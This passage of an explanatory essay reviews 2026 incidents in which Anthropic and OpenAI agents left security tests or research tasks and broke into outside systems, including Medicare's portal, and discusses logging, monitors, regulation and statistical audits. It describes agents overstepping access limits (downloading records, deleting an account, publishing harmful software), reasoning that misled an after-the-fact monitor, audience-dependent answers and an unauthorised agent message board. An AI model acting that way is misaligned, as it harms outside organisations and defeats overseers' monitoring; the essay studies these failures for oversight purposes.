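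Keeping a small part of the log for longer would reduce both problems. The company could program the robot to save ten minutes of data around every contact, emergency stop or reported injury, and keep it until the patient can no longer sue. At two megabits a second, even the video would take up only about 150 megabytes per event. The patient would have evidence of what the robot detected, and if she stepped out of the doorway, the company could prove it.

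## AI agents that reached real systems in 2026

A software agent is a language model, a neural network trained to produce text, that can also use tools such as a web browser. Unlike the hospital robot, it has no body, fixed job or physical workplace. It works through a task by choosing one action after another, sometimes for more than a day. People still want to know before release what it will do and, when something goes wrong, what it did and why. In 2026 several agents entered computer systems belonging to outsiders, often while developers were testing the agents.

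### Four tests that reached outside systems

The American company Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can hack before it releases them, so that it knows how strong its safeguards must be. In a typical test, the model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. On 21 July 2026, Anthropic's rival OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from such a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its records and on 30 July described three incidents of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it added a fourth in a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

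All four incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside partner. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also did not say which systems were off limits. The models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking because Anthropic wanted to measure their full ability.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | Effect outside it | How it ended |
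|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target and could not end the task | It entered an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its computing allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | It downloaded user records and, in one run, deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
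| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | It broke into one outside system and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The model treated the real internet as part of the exercise | It published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records but missed a set that contained the fourth incident. A second search covered 481 million records. A simple filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The review found no other case as serious.

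### Intent and recklessness

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the models had written that their surroundings were simulated. In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. It now also attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the models read evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and to recklessness, a willingness to pursue a task even when that could cause harm.

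The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning that clearly described new evidence as real. Early on, the model wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and then concluded that it was still in a simulation.

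The investigators also edited the record and reran the model from chosen points. When they made the signs of a real system clearer shortly before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, with or without the clearer signs. Only an explicit statement that it was connected to the live public internet reliably stopped it from publishing by its planned route.

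Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but acted on the assumption that it had permission. When investigators added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the model still acted against it in about two-thirds of reruns. A notice that access was not permitted reduced that share to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

The internal research model stopped by itself, which Anthropic treated in July as an encouraging sign. But when investigators reran it from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would need about 120 more actions to have an even chance of stopping. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might never have stopped.

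Anthropic found no sign that any model pursued a goal beyond its exercise, worked with other agents or hid what it had done. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times. The company therefore considers the incidents serious but not a new kind of failure. That is a fair reading of the evidence on intent, but it is only partly reassuring because the models needed no wider goal to do harm.

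Anthropic uses "recklessness" for a pattern of behaviour, whether or not the model knew better, while in criminal law the word usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Anthropic looked for signs that the model knew better with a tool that turns a network's internal activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output suggested the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the output can include made-up details.

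### A test with live connections is already a deployment

Anthropic ran these tests to decide how to release its models, so they were pre-deployment audits on its schedule. But Opus 4.7 downloaded one company's user records, and for that company the model was already in use. A test that can harm outsiders is a deployment for them, as Uber's test drives in Tempe were for pedestrians. Such a test needs the same protections as any other deployment, including live monitoring, someone who can stop it, and a plan for warning the people it affects.

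Closing accidental connections will not be enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

They had a reason to do so, because a sealed exercise may not show how an agent behaves on real websites. A compromise is to let the agent reach only a short list of real systems whose owners have agreed to take part, and to block everything else with controls the agent can't change. The list would work like a driverless car's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself. An auditor could check the block before the test began.

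### OpenAI's incidents and the Medicare portal

OpenAI had more incidents. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an intelligence agency responsible for cybersecurity, says the models in the Hugging Face incident, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, were taking a test of their maximum hacking ability. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed the incident only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

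Nolan (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and began a new process for reporting safety problems internally. By 16 October the total had reached 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026).

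The best-documented case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaks into a Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
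| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency that runs the portal confirms the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reveals the breach | 97 |

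The agent in the Medicare case had been asked to research medical spending, not to take a hacking test. It turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from another health agency. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Anthropic expects the behaviour seen in its own incidents to be unlikely when nobody has told the model to attack anything. The Medicare case does not refute that, because it involved another company's model, but it shows that an ordinary research task can end in a break-in.

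OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings. The company's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems were potentially compromised. According to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*, the government ordered its own forensic investigation, so it did not have to rely on OpenAI's review alone.

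### A cause, a warning and a remedy

A developer needs to know the cause, or the next model may do the same thing. Anthropic found no single cause but identified several factors that made the behavior worse, including that the exercises offered no working way to exit. When investigators told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every rerun, within four turns of losing its target.

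Another was Anthropic's decision to release a version of Mythos 5 that had not practised on impossible tasks, where the right response was to accept failure. Anthropic had also trained a version with this practice. The released version did slightly worse on tests of its behaviour, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs, and staff found the released version much more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving out the practice tasks a mistake.

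The Australian government needed a warning long before an explanation, because it could have closed the weakness and begun checking other systems with just the portal's address and the date. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports Albanese's complaint that OpenAI took too long. OpenAI had searched billions of agent runs, which may explain why it took until August to find the incident, but not why it then waited another 29 days to send an email or why it used an inbox for members of the public. The government added nine days to the delay, which a direct contact for AI developers might have avoided.

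Anthropic was faster once it had looked for incidents. It identified its first three on 24 July and notified the three affected organisations on 27 July, although it had not yet reached one of them when it published its account. But the earliest of those incidents dated from April and the fourth from January, and prompt notice is much less useful when the developer takes months to detect an incident.

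The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not detected the intrusion. Their users therefore had no way to protect themselves or complain until somebody told them. Those users might want a lost account restored, advice about exposed data, or compensation. The European Union's new product liability rules would probably not help, because they cover products that have reached the market, not models in internal tests. A user would have to rely on data protection law or show that the developer was careless, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's logs.

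### Why agents are hard to predict

Nobody can list everything an agent might meet when its task is to "find this information" on the internet, whereas Waymo can at least count how many stopped school buses its cars meet. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. A network fault and a broken target were enough to produce that combination, which an auditor might easily overlook.

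An agent's tools also change, and adding one can matter as much as a software update does for a car. A model can do more harm with a payment card or an email account than without one, so a test of the model alone may be out of date as soon as an operator connects a new tool.

Task length also matters. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. When investigators reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope just before its next action, it stopped 90% of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time. A short test would have overstated how well the model follows limits.

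Agents can also influence one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how an unauthorised message board emerged among the company's agents before the attack. A developer that tests one agent at a time would not see such communication.

Anthropic has since built simulated versions of the incidents and added them to its pre-release tests. In a hacking exercise whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31%, and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The improvement is large, but the AI system that ran the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are not estimates of how often the models behave this way in ordinary use.

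### Volkswagen and models that recognise a test

All such tests lose value if the machine can detect them. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and fully control their exhaust only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) warn in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that the same deception is possible with machine learning, where it would be harder to see.

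Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the rule that detected emissions tests, so investigators could look for it in the software and prosecutors could look for the people responsible. A language model could learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. Researchers helped expose Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for an agent would be a test with connections to real systems, but tests like that harmed outsiders in 2026.

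In every run of Anthropic's simulated exercises where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, its reasoning described the situation as fake in some way. It treated everything as simulated in 76% of those runs, and in the other 24% it treated the computers as real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only after describing their surroundings as simulated.

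The newer models were right that they were in a simulation, and they might behave well in a system they recognized as real. But models can also mistake a real system for a simulation. When investigators replayed the internal research model's deliberation about whether it had reached the real internet, it wrongly concluded in 75% of the replays that it had not.

Claude behaved badly when it wrongly thought it was in a test. This danger is partly the reverse of Volkswagen's, whose cars behaved well when they correctly detected one. Anthropic suggests that training may contribute, because many training tasks are simulations. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 situations a model has met were simulated, and it now sees evidence that is 20 times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation. The chance that it is on the real internet rises only from 0.1% to about 2%. Even a model that reasoned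 soundly would then conclude that it was probably in a simulation when it was on the real internet, where the mistake matters most. A better rule would be to avoid any action that would be wrong if the system were real, unless the instructions name that system as a target.

These figures are based on what the models wrote, so they do not directly measure how well a model can tell a test from reality. A model that recognised a test but did not say so would not appear in them. Other AI models also did much of the classifying. Some exercises may have been recognisable as tests because an AI system wrote the messages that were supposed to come from people.

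Scaramuzza and colleagues propose a cryptographic proof that a specific approved model produced a given result, without revealing the model. This could catch a company that passes an audit with one model and then runs another. It would not have caught Volkswagen, because its cars ran the same software in the test and on the road.

### What an agent's log must hold

The 2026 investigations depended on complete records of what the agents did. Judging by how the investigators used those records, a useful log needs to include at least the following.

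| What the log keeps | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The instructions, including any limits | Whether anybody told the agent what was off limits |
| Every action and its result, with the time | What the agent did |
| The outside systems it contacted and the accounts it used | Whom to warn |
| The model version, its tools and its safeguards | Which other agents may share the fault |
| The text available to the model at each step | What evidence it had |
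| The model's written reasoning | What reasons it gave |
| Any alerts, and how people responded | Whether somebody could have stopped it |

The fifth row is easy to overlook. On long tasks, software condenses the earlier part of the record so that the model can keep working. When questioned before one such condensation, Mythos 5 almost never admitted that its actions might affect real systems, but just afterwards it admitted this about 40% of the time. An investigator who read only the full history would not know what the model could still see.

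With a good log and a saved copy of the model, investigators can also return to the moment before a harmful act, change one fact and see what happens. Crash investigators can't do this, so nobody could rerun George McGee's drive without Autopilot. The method is still imperfect, because another AI model has to simulate the outside world's responses, and the record may already contain misbehaviour that makes further misbehaviour more likely.

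The written reasoning is the easiest part of the log to misread because it resembles an explanation. The model may leave out what influenced it or justify a choice it would have made anyway. When investigators asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might cause real harm, 13% of its ordinary answers included that possibility, compared with 27% when it was told that its operators would not read the answer. At least some of its statements therefore depended on the audience as well as the evidence.

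Anthropic tested whether an AI monitor that reviews logs afterward would have caught the incidents, and the reasoning misled it too. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning described a simulation and the monitor concluded that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But it caught the internal research model only because that model's reasoning described the harm it was causing. A reviewer should therefore judge the actions first, without the reasoning, and then read the reasoning for anything the actions do not reveal.

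### Rules for the most capable models

Legislators wrote most of the current rules before these incidents. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework works like licensing in practice, partly because the government had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. Access before release would come too late for incidents like these, since several involved models that their developers were still testing or using only internally.

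California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the Medicare breach would probably not count.

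The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If that deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, OpenAI's report would have been due by 17 August, more than three weeks before it emailed Australia. It is unclear whether the deadline covers a break-in outside Europe by an internal agent. Even if it does, the report would go to European officials, not the portal's owner.

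OpenAI says it wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit both laws. The framework allows for risk assessments during development and after release, and lists investigations of serious incidents among the sources for those assessments.

OpenAI has also set rules for itself. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that works by trial and error. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be difficult. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. The review before staff use is a clear improvement because the Medicare agent was internal.

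OpenAI now trains its models without internet access and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that the company monitors all internal uses that involve tools. The monitoring matters more than the speed of the stop, because nobody orders a stop until somebody notices a problem, and detection reportedly took about a week in the Hugging Face case.

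METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to records and staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR and three other organisations that will work inside the company. Both arrangements depend on the developer's consent. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine American industries and finds that public bodies are more involved where risks are severe and uncertain and claims are costly to verify. It recommends that governments take part directly in the most critical tests of advanced AI, which could require hundreds of staff in a large jurisdiction.

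### Auditing as statistical risk control

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes treating audits of AI in use as a statistical problem. An auditor would turn a requirement into a measurable limit, continuously estimate the risk that the system is breaking it, and intervene when the risk becomes too high.

An auditor who runs an ordinary statistical test every day will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. Vadlamani and colleagues point to methods that avoid this. Suppose the limit is one break-in per 10,000 runs, and the auditor wants to detect a rate ten times higher. The auditor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 10 after each break-in and by about 0.9991 after each clean run, and intervenes if it reaches 20. If the agent is within the limit and the runs are independent, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at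 most 5%, however often the auditor checks. Two break-ins within roughly the first 1,800 runs would trigger intervention.

Such a method could miss break-ins like those Anthropic found. Anthropic's July review identified them in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That is low enough to say with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000, by the usual calculation for rare events (an extension of the 3/*n* rule). The models would have passed an audit with that limit, although they had already broken into three organisations.

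The calculation also assumes that the runs were independent and that the search found every break-in. But four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise and hit the same company, and the search had missed a set of records. Most importantly, the average includes many runs in which nothing prompted the model to leave the exercise. In simulations that recreated the dangerous conditions, Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs. Similarly, for Waymo's cars around school buses, the rate per encounter matters more than the rate per mile.

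Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge that AI safety has no agreed, measurable definition. Their example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists found it biased by one definition of fairness, and its developer defended it by another. For agents, "unauthorised access" is easier to define than fairness, but an auditor still has to decide whether reading a public page on the wrong website counts as much as deleting somebody's account.

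They would also count an audit as a success if it leads to a new version that passes. But a developer could produce a passing version by training the model on whatever the audit measures, and a model that had learned to recognise the audit would also pass. The auditor should therefore keep some test conditions secret and change them between versions.

The method works well for frequent, minor failures, such as an agent opening files it does not need. A developer could set a limit, watch the score and withdraw a version before too many failures accumulate. Break-ins need a faster response because the first one may already have harmed somebody. A single confirmed break-in should be enough to stop the agents involved, warn the system's owner and begin an investigation.
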